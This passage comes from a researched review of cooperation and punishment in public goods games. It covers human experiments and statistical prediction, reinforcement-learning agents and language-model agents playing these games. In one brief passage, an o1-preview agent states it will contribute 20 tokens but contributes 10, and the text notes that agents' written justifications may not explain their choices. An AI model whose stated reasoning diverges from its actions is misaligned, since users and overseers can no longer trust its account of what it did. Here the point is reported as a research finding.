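Contributions are a poor measure of whether a group benefits, because they leave out what punishment destroys. Alsobay and colleagues therefore measured welfare by what players finally earned, on a scale they call normalized efficiency:

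(group's earnings − earnings if nobody gives) / (earnings if everybody gives everything − earnings if nobody gives)

If nobody punishes or rewards, the result is 0 for a group that never contributes and 1 for a group that always contributes everything. It can fall below 0 when players give little and punish a lot.

In the usual group of four, each player has 20 tokens and the MPCR is 0.4. The group earns 80 tokens if nobody contributes and 128 if everybody contributes everything. Suppose the chance to punish raises each player's contribution from 14 to 16 tokens, and the group spends three tokens on punishment in that round.

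| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Each player gives | 14 | 16 |
| Group's earnings from the pool and tokens kept | 113.6 | 118.4 |
| Punishers spend | 0 | 3 |
| Targets lose | 0 | 9 |
| Group's final earnings | 113.6 | 106.4 |
| Normalized efficiency | 0.70 | 0.55 |

With punishment, contributions rise by 14 percent but normalized efficiency falls by 21 percent. Each token spent on punishment costs the group four tokens in total, while each extra token contributed gains it only 0.6. Each punishment token must therefore raise contributions by about 6.7 tokens for the group to break even. This is easier in a long game if early punishment keeps contributions high for many rounds.

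On average, punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 percent of players' tokens in the first wave and from 74 to 82 percent in the second. But normalized efficiency fell from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first wave and from 0.72 to 0.68 in the second, though the drop in the second wave narrowly missed statistical significance.

The effect of punishment varied widely around these averages, depending on the version of the game. In the first wave, Alsobay and colleagues ran each version only once, so they combined similar versions into 20 clusters. Across these clusters, the effect ranged from a 43 percent gain in efficiency (from 0.56 to 0.80) to a 44 percent loss (from 0.78 to 0.44). In the more precise second wave, it ranged from a 29 percent gain to a 44 percent loss.

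The true range is probably narrower, because the highest and lowest of 20 noisy estimates are usually more extreme than the true effects. Alsobay and colleagues estimate that real differences between versions account for a little over a third of the variation in measured effects, and chance for the rest. Their tests still indicate that chance alone is unlikely to explain the variation.

### Predicting the new games

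If the differences are systematic, someone who knows the rules of a new game should be able to predict how well a group with punishment will do. Alsobay and colleagues fitted five statistical models to the first wave and tested them on the 20 new pairs. Each model used the game's features and the average efficiency of groups that could not punish to predict the efficiency of groups that could.

The best model was an elastic net, a form of regression that shrinks the weight of features that contribute little. It included every feature and every combination of two. To compare it with human judgment, Alsobay and colleagues gave the same task to 500 online workers and 53 academics.

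| | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Elastic net | 53% |
| Ordinary regression | 38% |
| Average forecast of laypeople | 5% |
| Average forecast of experts | 2% |

A score of zero is no better than guessing the first wave's average every time. None of the 553 people beat the elastic net, and the experts did no better than the laypeople. Evidently, people can know that a feature matters without knowing how it combines with a dozen others.

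The comparison somewhat favors the model, which had learned from games on the same platform with similar players. Only six of the 53 experts were recruited as authors of papers on public goods games, and the experts were unpaid, while laypeople could earn a bonus for accuracy. The margin of error is also wide because there were only 20 pairs to predict. The 95 percent interval for the model's advantage just includes zero against the experts and just excludes it against laypeople.

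### What mattered most

To find out which features the model relied on, Alsobay and colleagues shuffled the values of one feature at a time among the 20 new pairs. If the predictions got much worse, the feature was important.

| Feature | Increase in prediction error | Effect on groups that can punish |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 60% | Helps |
| Tokens start in the pool | 18% | Helps if players can give any amount, harms if they must give all or nothing |
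| Number of rounds | 11.5% | More rounds help only if players can chat |
| Rewards | 4.6% | Help |
| Effect of punishment relative to its cost | Close to zero | Unclear |

Communication was more than three times as important as any other feature. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that groups that can talk can agree on how much to give and whom to punish, which should reduce revenge and the temptation to leave punishment to others, but they did not test these explanations. One group of 15 instead used the chat to agree to spend all their tokens on rewarding each other every round. They earned so much more than full contributors would have that Alsobay and colleagues excluded the game as an outlier.

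Longer games made punishment more beneficial only when players could talk. A group that agrees on a standard early may benefit from it for many rounds with little further punishment, while a group that never agrees may keep punishing. Game length increased the benefit of punishment less when players could see each other's earnings. Seeing that people who left the punishing to others earned more might have discouraged those who were paying for it.

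This result seems to conflict with the 50-round experiment by Gächter, Renner and Sefton, in which a longer game was enough to turn the losses from punishment into gains. The two may be compatible, since the longest online games had 30 rounds. The interaction also comes from a statistical model of many different games, and an experiment that varied only length and communication would be stronger evidence.

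### What the two accounts would have predicted

On the simplest self-interest account, nobody punishes, so none of these features should change the effect of punishment. The more plausible version, based on repeated play, implies that the number of rounds, whether players know which round is last, and the MPCR should matter, because they determine what a player can gain from keeping others cooperative. Whether tokens start in the pool should make no difference, since the payoffs are the same. Chat could help selfish players settle on one of many possible equilibria, but when they know which round is last, they have no reason to keep their promises.

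If norm enforcement explains cooperation, communication should be near the top of the list, because it lets a group set a standard and agree to enforce it. Fehr and Schurtenberger had already found that stating a standard raised contributions only in groups that could punish. The importance of communication is therefore the best evidence for norm enforcement in this study, and the interaction with game length also fits. Starting the tokens in the group's fund might also change what players consider normal, because they then have to take from the group to keep them. But neither account predicts that this would help when players can give any amount and do harm when they can't.

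The result for the effectiveness of punishment fits poorly with theories of social preferences. Inequality-averse players should punish more readily when each token spent takes more from a free rider, and laboratory players do respond to the price of punishment. Part of the explanation may be that effectiveness changes welfare and contributions differently. Punishment that takes four tokens for each one spent deters better than punishment that takes one, but each token spent destroys five in total instead of two. Alsobay and colleagues also acknowledge that their model may have fitted chance patterns in the first wave that hid a real effect.

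A low ranking is not strong evidence against the self-interest account either. The model's inputs included how well groups did without punishment. If a higher MPCR makes everybody more cooperative, whether or not they can punish, that input already reflects most of its effect, and shuffling the MPCR will hardly change the predictions. The ranking therefore shows which features help predict the outcome once punishment is available, not which ones cause people to cooperate in general.

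### The limits of an online sample

Without punishment, the online players gave almost three quarters of their tokens, much more than the students in any of the 16 cities. About half of the games included chat, which probably explains some of the difference. When contributions are already that high, punishment can't raise them much, but it can still greatly reduce welfare. The average loss of welfare might therefore not apply to groups that start by giving a third of their tokens, as Nottingham's students did before punishment doubled their contributions.

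Alsobay and colleagues recruited all their players through two websites, Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, and did not compare populations. They expect their model to do worse in populations that punish differently. The data are public, so other researchers could count how many of the 15,471 recorded punishments were antisocial, meaning that they fell on people who had given at least as much as the punisher. If the versions with the largest losses also had the most antisocial punishment, the online results and the 16-city results might have the same cause.

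The effects of punishment are even less certain outside the laboratory. In MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026), Almaatouq, one of the researchers, warned of a large gap between these games and real problems such as vaccination or recycling. He advised policymakers to run a similar experiment in the setting they care about. The 16-city study supports this advice, since the same rules that nearly doubled contributions in Boston slightly reduced them in Athens.

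## Agents trained by reward or by imitation

Researchers can give an artificial agent a single motive, which they can't do with a person. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries out actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts itself so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. If the reward is only the agent's own payoff, the agent is selfish by design.

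Unlike the selfish player of game theory, such an agent doesn't know the rules, starts by acting almost at random and never reasons backwards from the last round. It has to learn from experience that giving loses tokens, much like the people who put coins into Burton-Chellew and West's black box. This makes it a working model of the self-interest account in which players learn from results instead of reasoning ahead.

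### Learning from one's own reward

Suppose four agents play a single round with 20 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.4, and can give either everything or nothing. One of them gives everything with probability p, which depends on an adjustable number θ:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ))

Giving everything costs this agent 12 tokens, whatever the others do. A common training method moves θ a small step in the direction that raises the expected reward. If η sets the size of the step, each update is

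change in θ = −12 × η × p(1 − p)

If p starts at 50 percent and η is 0.1, p falls to 21 percent after five updates and 11 percent after ten. The other agents' choices don't appear in the formula, so more generous partners would not slow the fall.

Now suppose each agent's reward is the group's total earnings. Twenty tokens in the pool become 32, so a full contribution raises the reward by 12 instead of lowering it by 12. The minus sign becomes a plus, and p rises to 89 percent after ten updates. The shared reward has removed the conflict between the agent's interest and the group's, so these agents have not learned to sacrifice anything.

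Repetition could in principle sustain cooperation among agents with separate rewards, if they remember earlier rounds and value later ones. But a threat to stop contributing works only if the other agents have learned to respond to it, and all of them start with near-random behaviour. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites many studies in which self-interested agents starting from scratch failed to learn to cooperate in social dilemmas unless researchers modified them.

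Much of this research uses a game called Clean Up. Five agents move around a small two-dimensional world with an orchard and a river, and each apple an agent picks is worth one point to that agent alone. As pollution builds up in the river, apples grow more slowly and eventually stop growing. Agents can clean the river, but they can't pick apples at the same time. Cleaning is therefore a contribution to a public good, and staying in the orchard is free riding.

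Agents in Clean Up must learn how to cooperate as well as whether to. They see only images and choose small movements, and one unskilled cleaner makes little difference to the river. An agent that never cleans may have learned that cleaning doesn't increase its reward, or it may never have become good enough at cleaning to learn whether it does.

Researchers have made agents cooperate in Clean Up by adding terms to the reward. One term penalises agents for earning more than the others on average, which resembles the dislike of being ahead in Fehr and Schmidt's model. Another rewards agents for matching how cooperative the others are, which turns them into conditional cooperators. Hughes and colleagues describe a further study in which simulated evolution chose the added motives. Altruistic motives did not evolve when selection depended on each agent's own earnings, but they could evolve when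 it depended on the group's earnings. This agrees with the evolutionary models in which competition between groups favours cooperation.

### Practice at punishing

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied enforcement in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), first presented as *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020). Their agents foraged for berries, and one kind was poisonous. The harm came after a delay, so agents had trouble connecting it with what they had eaten.

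In some runs, the poisonous berry was taboo and agents had an incentive to punish those who ate it. Agents then learned to avoid the poison better, because punishment followed the mistake sooner than the illness did. In other runs, a harmless berry was taboo as well, and this pointless rule improved the group's results further. It produced more violations, which gave agents more practice at punishing. This practice helped because agents learned to comply only once others had learned to enforce the taboos.

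The taboos and the incentive to punish were built in, but the agents had to learn how to catch violators and which berries to leave alone. The study therefore can't explain why anyone would punish at a loss, since its punishers had an incentive that Fehr and Gächter's players lacked. It does suggest that enforcement can be a skill that groups lose or never acquire if they rarely practice it. Laboratory experiments with people leave this out, because assigning punishment points takes no skill.

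### Learning what a group disapproves of

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), groups could develop their own rules, whereas the berry study fixed them in advance. The agents learned separately, except that each could see every act of punishment in the group. Each agent had a component that classified observed behaviour as approved or disapproved, and a built-in motive to punish in line with the group.

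The agents had to learn what the group approved of. Social norms emerged in groups containing these agents, but the norms helped the group only under some conditions. This fits the argument that punishment can stabilise bad rules as well as good ones, since an agent that punishes whatever others punish will enforce a rule whether or not it is useful.

The built-in motive is stronger than any that researchers have established in people, so the study only shows how a norm could spread and last if people had such a motive.

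Agents can also learn rules without seeing any punishment. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents inferred the rules by watching experienced agents, and groups kept their rules even as members came and went. But the agents were disposed to comply with whatever rules they inferred. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan distinguish learning what a norm requires from being motivated to follow it, and leave the question of motivation open. They suggest that an agent without this disposition might still comply if it learned to expect punishment.

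### Agents and people by the same river

Neither of these studies of sanctions checked its agents against people playing the same game. McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, did so with 120 agents and 120 human participants in Clean Up. Each agent's reward was

r = apples collected − α × max(c̄ − c, 0) − β × max(c − c̄, 0)

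Here c is how much pollution the agent has cleaned and c̄ is the group's average. The researchers drew α from the range 2.4 to 3.0 and β from the range 0.16 to 0.20. At the midpoints of these ranges, an agent loses 10.8 points for cleaning four units less than average and 0.72 points for cleaning four units more.

McKee and colleagues call this a motivation for reputation. It differs from reputation in the self-interest account because these agents lose points for contributing less than the others even if nobody ever reacts. The formula has the same structure as Fehr and Schmidt's but compares contributions instead of earnings, so it is close to the norm of giving at least as much as the others do on average.

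In one condition players could tell each other apart and see who contributed, and in the other they were largely indistinguishable. Both agents and people cleaned and earned more when they were identifiable. For the agents this follows almost directly from the design, because anonymity hides the information that the added motive depends on.

Turn-taking is a better test of the model, because nobody had built it into the model. A group could divide the river into territories or have its members clean it in turns. Both agents and people relied more on turns and less on territories when they were identifiable, but the effect was much weaker in people. The reported test statistics imply that identifiability accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in turn-taking within groups of agents, but only about 9 percent within groups of people.

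We cannot tell from the human result which motive people had. Players could give up four points to fine another player 40, and it is hard to fine an earlier free rider if everybody looks the same. A selfish person therefore also had more reason to clean when identifiable. Hughes and colleagues, who reported the comparison again in 2025, state that other models might fit it and that they do not claim reputation is what sustains human cooperation in the game.

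### Imitating successful villagers

Recent work uses language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, instead of agents that start with no knowledge. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) placed ten language-model agents in a simulated fishing village to test whether imitation and punishment could produce cooperation when the agents had not been told how their actions led to payoffs.

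The lake holds at most 300 fish. A villager's catch depends on effort and on how many fish are left, and the remaining fish then multiply. The stock can regrow by at most 45 fish a round (4.5 per villager) in the rich version of the lake and 15 in the harsh version. Every villager must eat a fixed amount each round, and a run ends when the fish are gone or the first villager starves.

Each round, each villager chose how hard to fish and whether to punish somebody, then proposed a rule for the village and voted on the proposals. In a simpler version of the simulation without language models, villagers sometimes copied a richer neighbour's strategy directly. The language models instead saw other villagers' effort and earnings and could respond in any way, so "imitation" describes their behaviour only loosely.

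The researchers also gave every language model a starting attitude, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" or "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". They then removed the vote, the information needed for imitation, or both.

| Average rounds survived | No vote | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| No imitation | 16.2 | 27.1 |
| Imitation | 17.6 | about 23.0 |

(The last figure is inferred from the overall average of 20.98, assuming equal numbers of runs in each cell.)

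Voting on a shared rule helped much more than imitation did. Imitation added little without a vote, and groups that voted survived for less time on average if they could also imitate. Gupta and colleagues suggest that villagers may copy whoever did best in the short term, especially in groups that start out selfish. Copying high earners can harm groups of people in the same way. However, the significance tests are hard to interpret because they compare each set of runs with a larger set that includes it.

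The study provides less evidence about punishment. When the researchers switched punishment off after 15 rounds in the simpler simulation, cooperation collapsed. They did not report the same test with language models. They also list the cost of punishing as zero, so an agent would save nothing by leaving punishment to others.

Survival is also an imperfect measure of cooperation, because some groups in the rich lake starved from fishing too little. In that lake, the choice among seven models from 2024 and 2025 accounted for 28 percent of the variation in survival, and the starting mix of attitudes accounted for 2 percent. Much of what looks like a village developing its norms may therefore come from what each model had learned before the simulation began.

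### Training on a shared reward

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to work as an organisation. One copy of the model acted as chief executive and could hire up to eight others as specialists. The copies exchanged messages and worked on tasks such as building software, proving theorems and managing investments. The researchers added up all members' rewards and gave every member the same credit for the total.

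Training took 200 steps, each of which updated the model using a large batch of attempts. The organisations became better at their work, and their members became more helpful to each other. The share of teams in which a specialist planned or offered to help a colleague rose from 10 percent to nearly 60 percent. The researchers then made saved versions of the model play a public goods game, which had not been one of the training tasks.

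| Training step | Share of tokens given without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49% | 94–97% |
| 100 | 81% | 94–97% |
| 150 | 31% | 94–97% |
| 150 to 180 | 31–47% | 94–97% |
| 186 to 200 | 50–53% | 94–97% |

Without punishment, every version gave generously at first, but from step 150 on, contributions tended to fall during the game. In 71 percent of those runs, nobody gave anything in the last round, compared with 23 percent at step 100. Contributions partly recovered later in training, so the model did not become steadily more selfish. Its contributions after 200 steps of training on shared reward were not significantly different from those after 50.

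Results from a second game, a stag hunt, suggest that the agents became more cautious. In a stag hunt, players do best if enough of them choose the stag, but each can take a smaller, guaranteed payoff by choosing the hare. Here, six of the eight players had to choose the stag to get the larger payoff. The share of agents choosing the stag fell from 98 to 56 percent over training. The agents mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff more often in their written reasoning, but they did not use more openly self-interested language.

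Zarov and colleagues conclude that cooperation became more conditional. It persisted where others enforced it or where it benefited the cooperator within the game, but declined where it depended on trust.

### Why cooperation did not carry over

An agent that helped a colleague under the shared reward gave up nothing, because both received the same credit, whereas a contributor in a public goods game gives up part of their own payoff. Training therefore gave the same reward to an agent that cared about the group and one that pursued whatever score its task set. Researchers can distinguish the two only in a game with private payoffs, where the score-pursuing agent has no reason to contribute unless others make it worthwhile.

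The researchers' way of assigning credit also taught agents little about free riders. If an organisation did well, training reinforced an idle member's behaviour as strongly as that of the members who had done the work. Over many attempts, training should still discourage idleness, since it lowers the total, but the signal is noisy. It also teaches agents to get the work done, which doesn't prepare them for partners who profit by exploiting them.

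Some of the agents' caution may have come from their training tasks. In environments where the aim was to build wealth, the researchers used a training formula meant to make agents more averse to risk. Any such aversion could carry over to a game where trusting others is risky. This is speculation, but researchers could check it by training agents without those environments.

It is also uncertain how much the shared reward contributed to these changes. Zarov and colleagues did not train a single-agent model on the same tasks for comparison, so the changes could come from reinforcement learning in general. The results also come from a single training run, and a second run might not produce a peak at step 100 or a collapse at step 150.

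### From agents to people

The pattern within each game resembles the one seen in human experiments, but this is weak evidence about the causes of human behaviour. A language model learns from text written by people, including discussions of fairness and free riding, so it can reproduce the pattern without having the motives behind it. The collapse between steps 100 and 150 has no human counterpart, because between those steps the model was trained on other tasks rather than gaining experience of the game, as human players do.

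Agents trained from scratch in Clean Up aren't trained on text, so they avoid the first problem. But they have only the motives their designers gave them. If agents with a particular motive behave like people, that motive is enough to produce the behaviour, but people may still behave that way for another reason.

High contributions under the threat of punishment fit both accounts, as they do with people. It would be more informative to know which agents paid to punish in an announced last round, and whether they punished the lowest contributors.

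## Language models in the Gürerk game: rewards instead of punishment

In early 2025, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had language models play Gürerk's game, in which players choose between a group that can punish and reward its members and one that cannot. One model contributed as much as people did, but every model used rewards more than punishment. The models that contributed least were reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer.

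### What changed from the human experiment

Each run had seven players, all copies of the same model, and lasted 15 rounds instead of 30. Agents saw their own choices, reasons and results from the last five rounds. As in the human game, they also saw what everyone else had done, but without names.

The instructions set no explicit goal, but they told agents to "reason deeply about the best strategy" when choosing a group. They also showed each agent its running total, and the sample history includes its rank. An agent could easily take this as a request to earn as many tokens as possible. When Andreoni showed people their ranks, they gave about half as much.

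The published prompts state the current round but not how many remain, so an agent couldn't reason backwards from a known last round. With seven players and a pool multiplied by 1.6, selfish players can sustain full cooperation by threatening to stop contributing if anyone free rides, provided the chance of another round is at least 0.56. Free riding was therefore not the only rational strategy.

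In the human game, everyone received another 20 tokens in the second stage. Agents in both groups evidently received them in the simulation too, although Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues mention them only for the sanctioning group. If only that group had received them, joining it would have been worth 20 tokens in itself. A sample history lists 20 second-stage tokens for a member of the sanction-free group, and the average earnings are possible only if both groups received them. Agents running o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, were in the sanction-free group 72 percent of the time and earned 39.8 tokens a round. They could have averaged at most about 29 if that group had not received the extra tokens.

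### Similar contributions, different sanctions

| | Tokens given | In the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Free riders | Earned per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Gürerk) | 18.3 | 92.9% (last round) | 1.66 | not reported | not reported |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.88 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 0% | 45.7 |
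| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.57 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 29.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.07 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.28 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 7.2% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.24 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 51.4% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 69.3% | 39.8 |

(The last five rows are reasoning models. Free riders gave five tokens or fewer. Models without a note had five runs.)

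The human average of 18.3 covers only the sanctioning group, while the models' averages appear to cover both groups. This makes models that often chose the sanction-free group look worse. Contributions also varied widely between cities in the replication by Lo Iacono and colleagues, so there is no single human benchmark.

Llama, a model from Meta, punished about once for every 17 times it rewarded. However, Llama's agents never met a free rider, while people met many in the first few rounds. Most of o1-mini's free riders were probably in the sanction-free group, where nobody could punish them. The ratios therefore don't show how these models would treat a free rider in their own group.

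Earnings give a rough estimate of how much the agents punished, because a reward only moves a token between players, while each punishment token reduces the group's earnings by four. Without punishment, Llama's agents would have earned 51.2 tokens a round. They earned 4.4 less, which implies about one punishment token per agent per round and, by the ratio in the table, about 18 reward tokens. This suggests that they did punish and that they gave each other nearly all their second-stage tokens as rewards.

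One Llama agent planned to "reward all agents equally". If every agent does this, each gets back what it pays out. Such rewards encourage contributions only if agents expect to lose them by free riding.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also report that the ordinary models earned more than the reasoning models, but this is true only on average. GPT-4o-mini gave almost 15 tokens a round but earned less than o1-preview and two of the three versions of o3-mini, apparently because its agents punished each other heavily.

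### Four patterns over time

The researchers sorted the models into four patterns:

- **Increasingly cooperative:** All four ordinary models reached high contributions and kept them up. One Llama agent gave 10 tokens in round one, 18 in round three and 20 in round six.
- **Increasingly defecting:** Contributions among o1-mini's agents collapsed, and most agents left the sanctioning group.
- **No change:** At low and medium effort, o3-mini hardly varied its contributions. One agent gave 10 tokens in every round.
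- **Unstable:** o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini swung between cooperating and free riding.

One o1-mini agent began in the sanctioning group and gave 10 tokens, writing that this balanced personal gain with support for the group. The others punished it so heavily that it finished the round with about −11 tokens. It then moved to the sanction-free group, gave nothing, and cited its loss as the reason for staying there. This behavior resembles payoff-based learning. Gürerk's players also did badly in the sanctioning group at first, but most eventually joined it.

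The unstable pattern is the least certain because it appeared only in the two models that were run just once. A second run might have looked quite different. Seven copies of a model reacting to each other also provide much less evidence than seven separate experiments.

### The reasons agents gave

Agents wrote a justification for every decision, and GPT-4o sorted the justifications into 15 categories, sometimes placing one in several. The table shows the reasons agents gave for their contributions.

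| | Cooperative models | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging cooperation | 91.5% | 28.1% |
| Benefiting from others without contributing | 0.1% | 28.3% |
| Nash equilibrium reasoning | 3.6% | 35.9% |
| Any economic reason | 86.4% | 92.0% |

The last row shows that the cooperative models also gave economic reasons most of the time. A Llama agent wrote that giving everything would maximise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". This is false for a single round, because each token returns only 0.23 tokens to the giver in a group of seven. Researchers would call a person who wrote this confused. But the claim could be true over many rounds, and the agent also hoped to influence how others used rewards and punishments. Its contribution might therefore come from a mistake, a long-term calculation or a preference for cooperation.

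Moral reasons appeared in only 1 percent of the cooperative models' justifications for contributing, but in 35 percent of their justifications for punishing or rewarding. Fehr and Schurtenberger found roughly the reverse in people, who have a clear norm about contributing but apparently not about punishing.

The agents' justifications may not explain their choices. One o1-preview agent wrote that it would contribute 20 tokens but contributed 10. Agents also saw their own earlier justifications, so they may have repeated a choice partly to stay consistent with what they had written.

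### Does reasoning make models free ride?

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concluded that reasoning models often fail to sustain cooperation, but their nine sets of results give this only limited support. Free riding was the most common behaviour only in o1-mini and in the single run of o1-preview, while medium-effort o3-mini had no free riders. The ordinary and reasoning models also differed in size, training and sometimes developer, so reasoning is only one possible cause of the difference in cooperation.

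The fairest way to see how reasoning affects contributions is to compare the three versions of o3-mini, which are the same model with different amounts of reasoning. Contributions rose from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium effort and 12.6 at high effort. The high-effort result comes from one run with many free riders, so this is weak evidence that more reasoning increases contributions, but it doesn't show that more reasoning reduces them.

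The researchers also varied the payoffs, the punishments and the wording of the instructions, with one run per variation for Llama and o1-mini. Llama always gave at least 86 percent of its tokens. Free riding by o1-mini fell from 69 to 46 percent when the instructions described the game as a community project, but the researchers judged that the wording did not significantly change its core behaviour.

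Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested the effect of reasoning more directly by prompting GPT-4o to reason. The model played one round of a public goods game in a group of four. It could contribute all of its 100 points or none, and contributions were doubled and divided equally. It contributed in 96 percent of trials when it answered directly, but in only 33 percent when it had to write out 15 reasoning steps first. Five or six steps were enough to produce most of the drop. Asking the model to reflect on its first answer and respond again reduced its cooperation rate by 57.7 percent.

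When nearly every first answer is to contribute, almost any change in the model's answers will make it look more selfish. But if the extra steps had only made its answers random, it would still have contributed half the time, so they must have pushed it towards keeping the points. They may have done so without improving its understanding of the game. In one example, the last of five steps was to account for uncertainty and maximise self-interest, a goal the prompt had not set. The request to reconsider may also have implied that the first answer was wrong.

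### Six games and five model families

Li and Shirado then compared ordinary and reasoning models in three cooperation games and three punishment games, with 100 trials for each model and game. The table shows the public goods game and two of the punishment games. In one, the model could give up six points to take 30 away from a partner who had not returned its generosity. In the other, it could do the same to someone who had taken points from a third person.

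| Ordinary → reasoning | Contributed | Punished own partner | Punished for a third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 96% → 20% | 13% → 4% | 98% → 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 100% → 2% | 100% → 74% | 100% → 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 23% → 0% | 90% → 79% | 95% → 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 99% → 93% | 92% → 74% | 97% → 100% |
| Qwen3-30B → with extended thinking | 64% → 0% | 96% → 57% | 100% → 59% |

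Reasoning models contributed less in all five families and gave less in the other two cooperation games. The Claude and Qwen results are especially useful because the researchers switched reasoning on and off within the same model. Switching it on lowered contributions by 6 percentage points in Claude and 64 in Qwen. Reasoning can therefore reduce cooperation, but how much depends heavily on the model.

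In every model family, reasoning models were less likely to punish their own partner, but DeepSeek's and Claude's were slightly more likely to punish on behalf of somebody else. The claim in the paper's abstract that reasoning models consistently reduce norm enforcement is therefore too strong.

DeepSeek-R1 never contributed but always punished on behalf of a third person. Neither self-interest nor a general commitment to cooperation explains both behaviors. The model may treat taking from others as a violation without treating a failure to give to them as one.

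The prompts also told the models that future interaction was uncertain. A selfish player who expected more rounds could have a reason to contribute or punish, so these results don't separate self-interest from norm following as clearly as results from a game that players know will last only one round.

### Mixed groups

Groups of identical agents can't show how a cooperative model responds to a selfish one, so Li and Shirado tested every possible mix of GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four. Each mix played 100 games of ten rounds.

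Groups of four GPT-4o agents earned a total of 3,932 points more than they would have without contributing, close to the maximum gain of 4,000. Groups of four o1 agents gained 740. The more o1 agents a group had, the less it earned.

In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, at least in the early rounds, by free riding on GPT-4o's contributions. GPT-4o then contributed less, and its contributions fell faster when there were more o1 agents. o1 contributed slightly more when it played with GPT-4o. In groups with two agents of each model, cooperation fell from 57.5 percent to below 50 percent.

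GPT-4o therefore behaved somewhat like a conditional cooperator, and its high contributions in groups of its own copies depended partly on who the other players were. This suggests a limitation of the Gürerk replay, in which Llama agents played only with other Llama agents. That might be why they kept contributing for 15 rounds.

### Quick and slow decisions in people

Li and Shirado compare their results with a 2012 study by Rand, Greene and Nowak, in which people who decided quickly were more likely to cooperate. One interpretation is that people cooperate by intuition and become more selfish when they stop to think.

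Later studies of people have had mixed results. Among those that Li and Shirado cite, Rand's 2016 review of the combined evidence supports the original idea, but Capraro and Cococcioni (2016) found that extreme time pressure made people more selfish. Confusion may also complicate the human evidence, since people who decide quickly have less time to work out the payoffs.

The comparison is also loose because an ordinary language model's direct answer isn't a human intuition. Li and Shirado suggest that GPT-4o's generosity may come from training with human feedback, and that reasoning models may have inherited a competitive approach from techniques developed for games such as poker. Researchers could test this speculation by training two copies of a model to reason, one on competitive tasks and one on tasks in which everybody can gain.

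### Punishing on someone else's behalf

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) examined third-party punishment in more detail. The main study compared 1,017 adults with 4,068 agents running four models. Each participant watched one player divide 30 points with another, either equally or unequally, with a split of at most 20 to 10. The participant had 10 points and could spend a set amount, from zero to nine, to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. Each of the 60 decisions involved a new pair of players, so punishing could bring no later benefit.

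All four models punished more often than people did. People punished more as the division became more unequal, and they punished less as the price of punishing rose. The models punished far more at a split of 16 to 14 than at an equal one, but further inequality made little difference.

Participants also rated how pleasant or unpleasant their feelings were and how strong. Liu and colleagues used these ratings, the price and the division to predict who would punish. The price accounted for 31 percent of the predictive weight in people and 11 to 28 percent in the models. The pleasantness rating accounted for 21 percent in people, 43 percent in o3-mini and 41 percent in DeepSeek-R1.

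The two reasoning models responded more to the price than the two ordinary models did, which made their behavior more like people's. They still punished more than people did, so reasoning did not make them play only for their own points.

Both people and models also punished more when asked to report their emotions. This doesn't show that the models felt anything, because a model writes its rating before its decision, and punishing may be more consistent with a very negative rating. The low weight of the price may also be weak evidence, since a model has no use for the points. People didn't have much at stake either, because each point was worth only a hundredth of a yuan.

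Reputation may also matter. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) reports that language-model agents punished significantly less on behalf of others when they could do so anonymously, though they still punished a substantial amount.

### Newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the Gürerk game with models from 2026, so it is unclear whether the differences between ordinary and reasoning models still hold. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) adapts this kind of game but adds managers and elections, so it is a different test.

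In another repeated game, reasoning models responded to their partner's strategy more strongly than non-reasoning models did, which counts against the idea that they free ride whatever their partners do. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2, and their average cooperation score was 91.2 with generous partners and 17.7 with extortionist ones. A conditional cooperator would behave this way, but a selfish player might too, to keep a generous partner cooperative.

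Punishment also remains an unreliable way to raise contributions. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that the option to punish lowered contributions in four of the nine models for which this comparison was possible.

### What equal contributions can hide

Llama's agents and Gürerk's players contributed almost the same amount, but their cooperation may depend on different things. If everyone in a group of seven gives 20 tokens, a player who switches to giving nothing gains 15.4. The other six can cancel that gain by spending 5.1 tokens on punishment, less than one each, and they spend nothing if the threat alone deters free riding.

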